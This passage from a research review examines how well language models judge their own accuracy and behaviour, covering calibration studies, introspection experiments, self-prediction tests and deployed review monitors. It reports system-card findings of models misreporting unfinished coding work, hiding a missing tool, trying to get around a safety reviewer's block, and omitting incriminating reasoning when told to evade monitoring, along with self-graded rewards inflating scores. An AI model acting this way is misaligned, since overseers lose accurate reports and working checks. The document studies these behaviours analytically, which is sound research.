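Agreement did worst partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC of agreement for DeepSeek could not have exceeded $(5+4\times0.5)/9\approx0.78$, even if its other five errors had ranked below every correct answer. The measured AUROC was 0.765, so these repeated errors account for nearly all of DeepSeek's shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

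The same limit is 0.875 for Claude, so something else must have contributed. One possibility is that the matching rule compared text rather than meaning, so it could count a reworded answer as a disagreement. Grouping answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for semantic calibration, avoids this.

The results for stated confidence are impressive but rest on only 17 errors across the two models. A tenth error from DeepSeek, made with more confidence than any of its correct answers, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to 0.86. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement, DeepSeek's AUROC rose to 0.973 and Claude's fell to 0.926, but the intervals for both changes include zero.

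Errors in the labels had a large effect too. Automatic marking initially classed 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Claude's as wrong. When the researchers checked these 26 by hand, seven were right, and two more were answers to the disputed question. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the benchmark had accepted would still count as correct.

The wording of the request also changed P(True). Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for P(True) again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect. P(True) moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A company that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer would therefore review a somewhat different set of answers after rewording its prompt, even if the meaning stayed the same.

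Longer texts are harder to test, because someone has to label each claim. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them against Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overruled 15 of those verdicts. The five claims still marked as contradicted had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the supported claims. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, but a reader who trusted every claim with a confidence above 0.8 would probably have accepted most of them.

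### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

The models in the TriviaQA test answered about nine in ten questions correctly. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) chose 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter are about invented people, places or works, and a quarter are about events after the model's training data end. The rest ask for obscure facts or for a value the researchers had deleted from a document. In August 2026 they ran 14 models without step-by-step reasoning and asked for a confidence figure after each response.

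| Model | Declined or hedged | ECE on its other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 0.37 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 43% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 0.74 |

Any definite answer about the invented subjects or the deleted values is wrong, so the calibration error there equals the model's average confidence. Much of the ECE in the table therefore measures how confident a model is when it makes something up. Models that were good at knowing when to abstain were not reliably good at stating sensible confidence. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged the most of the 14 models, but its calibration was only middling.

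Şenol and colleagues told the models to state a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer, and the models did so in 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Most models tended to state 1 instead, and two Claude models often gave figures such as 0.95, which the researchers think may express confidence in the decision to abstain. Software that read such a figure as the chance of a correct answer would treat "I don't know" as almost certainly right.

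*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 slightly older models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. Most models scored well below the people on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. That score combines calibration with two other tasks, one of which is a questionnaire where the model rates its own thinking, so it only partly measures how accurately a model judges itself.

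### Why high scores are compatible with the theorems

An AUROC of 0.956 is consistent with the theorem that, without labels, every estimate of calibration error fails in some possible world. Meyer and colleagues needed labels to compute that AUROC, and it measures discrimination rather than calibration. DeepSeek's P(True) was badly calibrated, averaging 0.78 when 91% of its answers were right, but it still usually ranked right answers above wrong ones.

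With 99 labels and an error rate of 9%, the cube-root formula gives a precision of about 0.10 for an ECE estimate, if the unknown constants are one. The calibration errors for DeepSeek (0.029) and Claude (0.048) are both smaller than this, so the experiment cannot show which model is better calibrated.

None of these experiments tests a diagonal argument, because trivia questions are not built from the system that answers them.

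### Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outsider's

A model can describe itself correctly without having any special knowledge of itself. For example, Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model, after writing a sentence, could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But erratic writing suggests a high temperature to any reader, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts later work in which a different model identified the temperature just as well when given the same prompt and sentence.

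Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own mental states that others can get only from outward signs. To test for it in language models, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Both models should have the same evidence, so researchers usually train models A and B on the same records of A's behaviour, then ask both to predict what A will do in new cases. If A can draw on internal information that B lacks, A should predict better.

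In 2024, Felix Binder and co-authors found that language models could predict their own behavior better than other models could, but only on simple tasks. Later results conflict with this finding. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both models improved a lot, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model could predict it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had several models predict which questions the others would answer correctly, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

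*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well a model's explanation of an answer helps predict what the model will do in other cases. The model's own explanations were more useful than those from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

This could happen without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes earlier work showing that models predict similar models better. A model is most similar to itself, and that work found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves once similarity was taken into account. The experiment used replacement explanations only from other model families, so it cannot separate similarity from privileged access.

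### Signals of error inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its errors that doesn't reach its self-reports. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to detect errors from the activations at the words of the answer. According to Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for one model on one data set, compared with 0.74 for the model's own verdict. In some cases, the activations pointed to the correct answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

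The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the model gave its verdict without such training, so part of the gap may be due to the labels. The probes also transferred poorly to other data sets, where methods that used only the model's output probabilities could match most of their performance. Still, Gollakota and colleagues' theorem on loss prediction suggests that a model with such a gap could have stated a better confidence estimate.

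Some of this internal information affects behaviour. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and co-authors on Gemma 3 12B, in which the probability of an answer predicted whether the model would abandon it after contrary advice. The model readily changed answers whose probability was below a certain level but rarely changed those above it.

A probe trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct may only be detecting that the question is hard. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, also trained probes to predict a model's correctness from the activations of a different model reading the same question. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On the full test sets, probes on the model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best alternative.

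Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about three-quarters or more of the questions, so signs that one model would succeed were also signs that the other would. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. They suggest that the factual advantage comes from the model retrieving facts from its own memory.

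This restriction biases the test against the outside probe. On these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the model under test will fail, but the probe learned from the full data that such signs predict success. The result still suggests that models have some internal information about their own recall, but it probably overstates how much that information helps on ordinary questions.

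Yax and colleagues also looked at what their ten models had learned from training to predict their own accuracy, which had raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy to 0.73. The trained confidence turned out to reflect two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly:

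$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical topics absent from the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence went back to tracking consistency. Trained confidence was therefore most likely to miss confident errors on unfamiliar topics.

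Yax and colleagues mention the argument about limited storage in a footnote, but a simpler explanation is that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and so may be unable to tell them apart by introspection. To learn which beliefs are false, it needs labels on similar questions. Another model might learn as much from those labels, so the high correlation does not establish that a model has privileged access to its own beliefs. The training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so the confidence came from modified copies of the models.

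### Models' descriptions of their own behaviour

People also ask models about their general conduct, such as whether they would lie under pressure. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' answers to such questions with their measured behaviour. Its nine evaluations covered traits such as demographic bias, cheating on tasks and sycophancy, which here means dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The models came from six developers and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

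Each evaluation had several conditions, which for sycophancy were academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model gave way in each subject, then asked the model to predict those rates and computed the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way, so its predictions gave no information about how the rates differed between subjects.

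| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted for themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
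| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Comparing the 0.35 with the 0.24 is unfair, because the 0.35 comes from averaging several predictions, which removes noise. A fairer test is to compare each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

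A weak result in self-prediction would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. Models were nearly alike in their accuracy across academic subjects, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. That share reached about 97% in tests of whether agents break policies, but models did not predict themselves well there either. Those tests involve long interactions and the models saw only the beginning, so difficulty forecasting the rest may explain part of the failure.

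After the researchers accounted for other models' average behaviour, a model's self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could come from self-knowledge or simply from reading the questions carefully.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that, on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. So a developer who can't measure a behaviour directly would get a less flattering and no less accurate forecast by asking the model about AI agents in general instead of about itself.

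The newest and largest models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement. Showing a model its own record on other conditions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it. This resembles the example of the company whose review threshold made every stated confidence wrong, except that here the training, rather than the model's report, caused the change.

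The gains were also narrow. Training a model on average rates helped it state average rates, but not predict its behaviour when shown the exact questions. Training on single prompts did not help with general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single run of the network contains whatever determines its response to one prompt, so training can connect a report to it, but no single run contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

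### Reporting implanted concepts

In most of these experiments, a model could have inferred its answer from the text in front of it. Lindsey's experiments with Claude models, first published in 2025, rule that out. He took a pattern of activity that represents a known concept, added it to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. According to Agolli, the most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

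Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could pass this test by detecting that something is odd, without recognising that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as alterations of their activations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

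Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. In one, the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by saying that Rome is the capital of France, and the model has to predict which of three levels describes how strongly its activations favour the fact over the claim. In one version of the task, Llama-3-70B's accuracy was 0.46. A simple classifier reached 0.50 using only numerical representations of the names "France" and "Rome", taken before the network had processed them. The task therefore doesn't require access to the model's internal state.

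Other results suggest that standard prompts may hide some of a model's ability to introspect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) implanted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. The model reported the implant in only 0.3% of cases, although its middle layers contained clear signs of it, which faded towards the output. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document had not merely made the model more likely to say yes.

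The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had implanted. With the document, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with 0.61 bits without it. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take 3.17 bits. This result is hard to explain by a general sense that something is odd. But an implanted concept may make its own name more likely to appear in the output, which would help the model name it without monitoring its activations.

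## Self-assessments in deployed systems

In the introspection experiments, researchers knew which concept they had implanted. Developers who observe systems in use often don't know the right answer, but they see self-reports that short test questions don't produce, such as an agent's claim to have finished a job. They publish some of these observations in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

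### False claims of finished work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model misrepresents its own work. In the first, OpenAI gives models coding tasks and counts how often the final message is misleading, for example because it reports a check that the model never ran. In the second, OpenAI gives models tasks that would normally require a search, but without a working search tool, and counts how often the final message doesn't disclose that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to disclose the missing tool ten times as often.

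OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so it does not expect the same rates in ordinary use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such reports. Astra improved on Sol in these tests, but a user can't tell from the ratios how far to trust a message that a job is done.

That depends on how often the agent fails and how often it reports a failure as a success. Suppose an agent reports success on every job it completes and on some of the jobs it doesn't.

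| Jobs completed | Failures reported as successes | Share of success reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 40% | 48% |
| 30% | 10% | 19% |

Cutting false reports by a factor of four helps on both easy and hard jobs. But the improved agent's success reports on hard jobs are still false far more often than the old agent's were on easy ones. A company that responds to the improvement by assigning harder jobs may end up with more false reports than before.

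Neither test requires a confidence figure, so neither measures calibration. Some developers also define calibration differently. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But not guessing is abstention, and Şenol and colleagues found that a model can abstain often and still state poorly calibrated confidence.

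OpenAI also tested Astra on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. Choosing questions this way can favour a new model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of all questions, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of questions that the old model got wrong, the old model will fail every one if it repeats its errors, while the new model will fail 10%. The conversations came from users of earlier models. If Sol was one of those models, some of Astra's advantage may come from the choice of questions.

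In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI assigned these flags by judging the model's chain of thought, which is partly a self-report of what the model is doing and why. But it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that Astra left out of its chain of thought. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

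### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Developers increasingly use models to grade models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of that model's system card is Claude evaluating Claude. In January, Anthropic (2026) published measures of how people use Claude, including how successful it is. The company generated them by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. A transcript may end before anyone has run the code or sent the letter Claude wrote, so Claude sometimes has to estimate success without seeing the outcome.

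In September 2026, Anthropic applied a similar method to its own research. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind this figure, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
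| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously |

In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and said in its post announcing the index that its own models had made the ratings.

These ratings are hard to check because the difference between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement. A moderate error rate would also change the result a lot. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude led, but wrongly credits Claude with leading 10% of the rest. The correction for an unreliable annotator then gives

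$$\frac{0.26-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.20,$$

so Claude would really have led 20% of the work. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 20% of the rest, the true share would be about 9%.

If the rater had always credited Claude with 10% of the work it didn't lead, the February figure would have been about 10% too, but it was below 1%. A constant error therefore can't explain the rise. The error may have grown, however, if more of the work in August was close to the line between AL3 and AL4. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic used the same rater and instructions for both months.

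People could check Claude's ratings directly by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the ratings Claude gave. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. Those evaluators could do this.

On 5 November, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, published an 11-week investigation into how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the view that Claude contributes a lot, but benchmark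 scores don't measure whether Claude led 26% of the work or only helped with it.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up, given six weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was 1.5 or more. That is at the bottom of METR's interval, so the estimate was not inflated, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. METR also relied on data from Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the broader point that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

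People's reports about their own work need checking too. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. This could be true even though progress increased only by a factor of 1.9. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole process is about 1.8 times as fast. The factor of 12 is also relative to working without AI, while the 1.9 is relative to a period when Anthropic already used it. But the staff's figure may also be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

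### Giving a review the power of veto

When a model reviews work, its developer has to decide what happens if the model rejects it. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model assesses certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. In a test that began just after such a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Mint reports that a monitor at Anthropic checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes place. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. The block rate doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful or how many harmful ones got through.

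These reviewers block actions. In November 2026 the philosopher Eno Agolli examined a stricter rule, which makes an agent give up any conclusion its own review rejects. Agolli calls this the veto.

In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without identifying an error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. This time the warning is mistaken, but the agent has no way to know that. The part of the agent that reviews its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

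Philosophers call this condition epistemic akrasia: believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. Many hold that a rational agent is never akratic, but that principle doesn't determine which of the two beliefs the agent should give up. On one view, a credible warning removes the justification for the conclusion even if the warning is mistaken, so the agent should give up the conclusion. Michael Titelbaum holds that the agent should instead give up the mistaken judgement about its reasoning. Others think it can rationally keep both beliefs. One danger is that the agent could then argue that its conclusion is true, so the warning must be misleading, and dismiss every criticism in the same way.

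Maria Lasonen-Aarnio offers the best defence of the veto, and it holds however this dispute is settled. She thinks the belief may remain justified, but that keeping it reflects a bad habit. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either give up its conclusion after every credible warning or never do so. If most credible warnings are accurate, always giving up the conclusion is the better policy. To do better still, the agent would have to respond to errors it had failed to detect, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks humans normally can't do.

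Agolli argues that the process an AI agent uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion might respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that the review can't access.

### A worked example

Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions, each flagged with a warning by an evaluator that is right nine times in ten. Of these, 100 are well-founded because sound reasoning produced them, and the other 900 are ill-founded. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one and scores nothing for giving one up. The signal is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones.

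| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |

The defence of the veto is right by a wide margin when the agent lacks the signal, but an agent that has the signal does better by keeping 140 conclusions than by giving them all up.

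Now suppose that the review relies on its own fallible check of the disputed reasoning, without access to the signal. When the check is favourable, 40 of 60 conclusions are well-founded, so the review approves. When it is unfavourable, only 60 of 940 are, so the review rejects.

| Signal | Review | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Share well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | 97% |
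| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

The review judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly (92%), approving 40 well-founded ones and rejecting 880 ill-founded ones. But the veto makes a difference only in the second row, where the review rejects 101 conclusions that the agent would keep. The review is right about only 44 of these (44%) and wrong about the other 57, so discarding all 101 lowers the score from 50 to 37.

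The review is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose reporting a conclusion to others earns or loses a point in the same way, and the agent can first run a check that always detects ill-founded reasoning but deducts 0.2 points from its score. Reporting all 140 conclusions unchecked scores 50. If the agent checks only the 101 disputed ones, it reports 57 of them and gains $57-20.2=36.8$ points. The 39 that the review approved add 37 without a check, for a total of 73.8. Agolli concludes that a negative review should prompt scrutiny, but should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's ability to tell sound reasoning from defective reasoning. This principle still allows a review to block a risky command, because the review can have more authority over actions than over beliefs.

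A developer could get the same score for reports by applying the veto first and reinstating whatever passes the check. The agent would lose only the 13 points it could have gained by using the disputed conclusions in its own reasoning in the meantime.

The example also depends on its equal weights, as Agolli acknowledges. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses two points instead of one, following the signal scores $95-90=5$, while the veto scores $38-2=36$. The veto scores higher whenever the penalty for an ill-founded conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the reward for a well-founded one, which is likely wherever errors have serious consequences. Even with equal weights, a slightly less accurate signal would lose its advantage. The signal is present for 44 of the 880 ill-founded conclusions that the review rejects, or 5%, and the advantage would disappear at 57, or 6.5%.

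It is also unknown whether any current system has such a signal. The probe results mentioned earlier concern whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli grants that no study has measured a signal of sound reasoning, or shown that such a signal keeps guiding a model after a credible warning while the model's review has no access to it.

### Training the conclusion and the review to agree

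A developer could reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its reviews agree, instead of imposing a veto. The agent could then earn the reward by dropping the conclusions it rejects on review, or by learning to approve the ones it keeps, which Agolli calls the echo. Either change can make the agent worse.

Two agents can disagree with their reviews equally often but need opposite repairs. Suppose each agent again has 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are well-founded, and its review rejects all 1,000. Both agents keep 140 conclusions, of which 95 are well-founded for the first agent and 45 for the second.

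| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score for conclusions kept, before any change | 50 | −50 |
| Same score under the veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reviews, before any change | 900 | 900 |
| Correct reviews under the echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto harms the first agent and helps the second, while the echo does the reverse. A training procedure that uses only how often the conclusions and reviews disagree can't distinguish the two agents. Under the echo, the review also adds no information beyond the agent's decision to keep the conclusion, so it no longer shows which conclusions are worth checking.

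Agolli cites experiments in which similar methods did harm, though none trained for this kind of agreement. When researchers prompted models to review their own answers without outside feedback, the models changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. In another study, the grades that models gave determined their own rewards, and the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. When a model was trained for a long time on rewards based on a majority vote among its own answers, its performance suddenly collapsed.

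### How to decide between the two rules

To test the veto, Agolli proposes giving agents investigations in which researchers know whether the reasoning was sound. Some should reach true conclusions through bad reasoning, and others should reach false conclusions through sound reasoning from misleading inputs. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a signal indicates sound reasoning or a correct answer. The agents would then receive warnings that vary independently in accuracy, assertiveness and the track record of their source.

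When an agent would keep conclusions that a review rejects, the important measurement is the share of them that are well-founded. As with tests that penalise wrong answers, keeping these conclusions is better than letting the review veto them if more than half are well-founded, assuming errors and well-founded conclusions carry equal weight. If errors count twice as much, the share must exceed two thirds.

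The researchers could also strengthen or suppress the signal and check whether this changes which conclusions the agent keeps without changing its review. Agolli would then compare three approaches on the same investigations, none of which the agents saw in training: a veto, training for agreement, and a review that can use the signal alongside its own checks. If Agolli is right, the veto should make agents discard more well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings, while the review that can use the signal should reduce disagreement without making the agent worse at choosing which conclusions to keep.

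Such a trial would produce few disputed conclusions. In the worked example, 1,000 warnings produced 101. If 57 of those 101 were well-founded, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 66%, so the true share could still be one half or less. If the share stayed at 56%, the interval would exclude one half only after about 230 disputed conclusions, or about 2,300 warnings.
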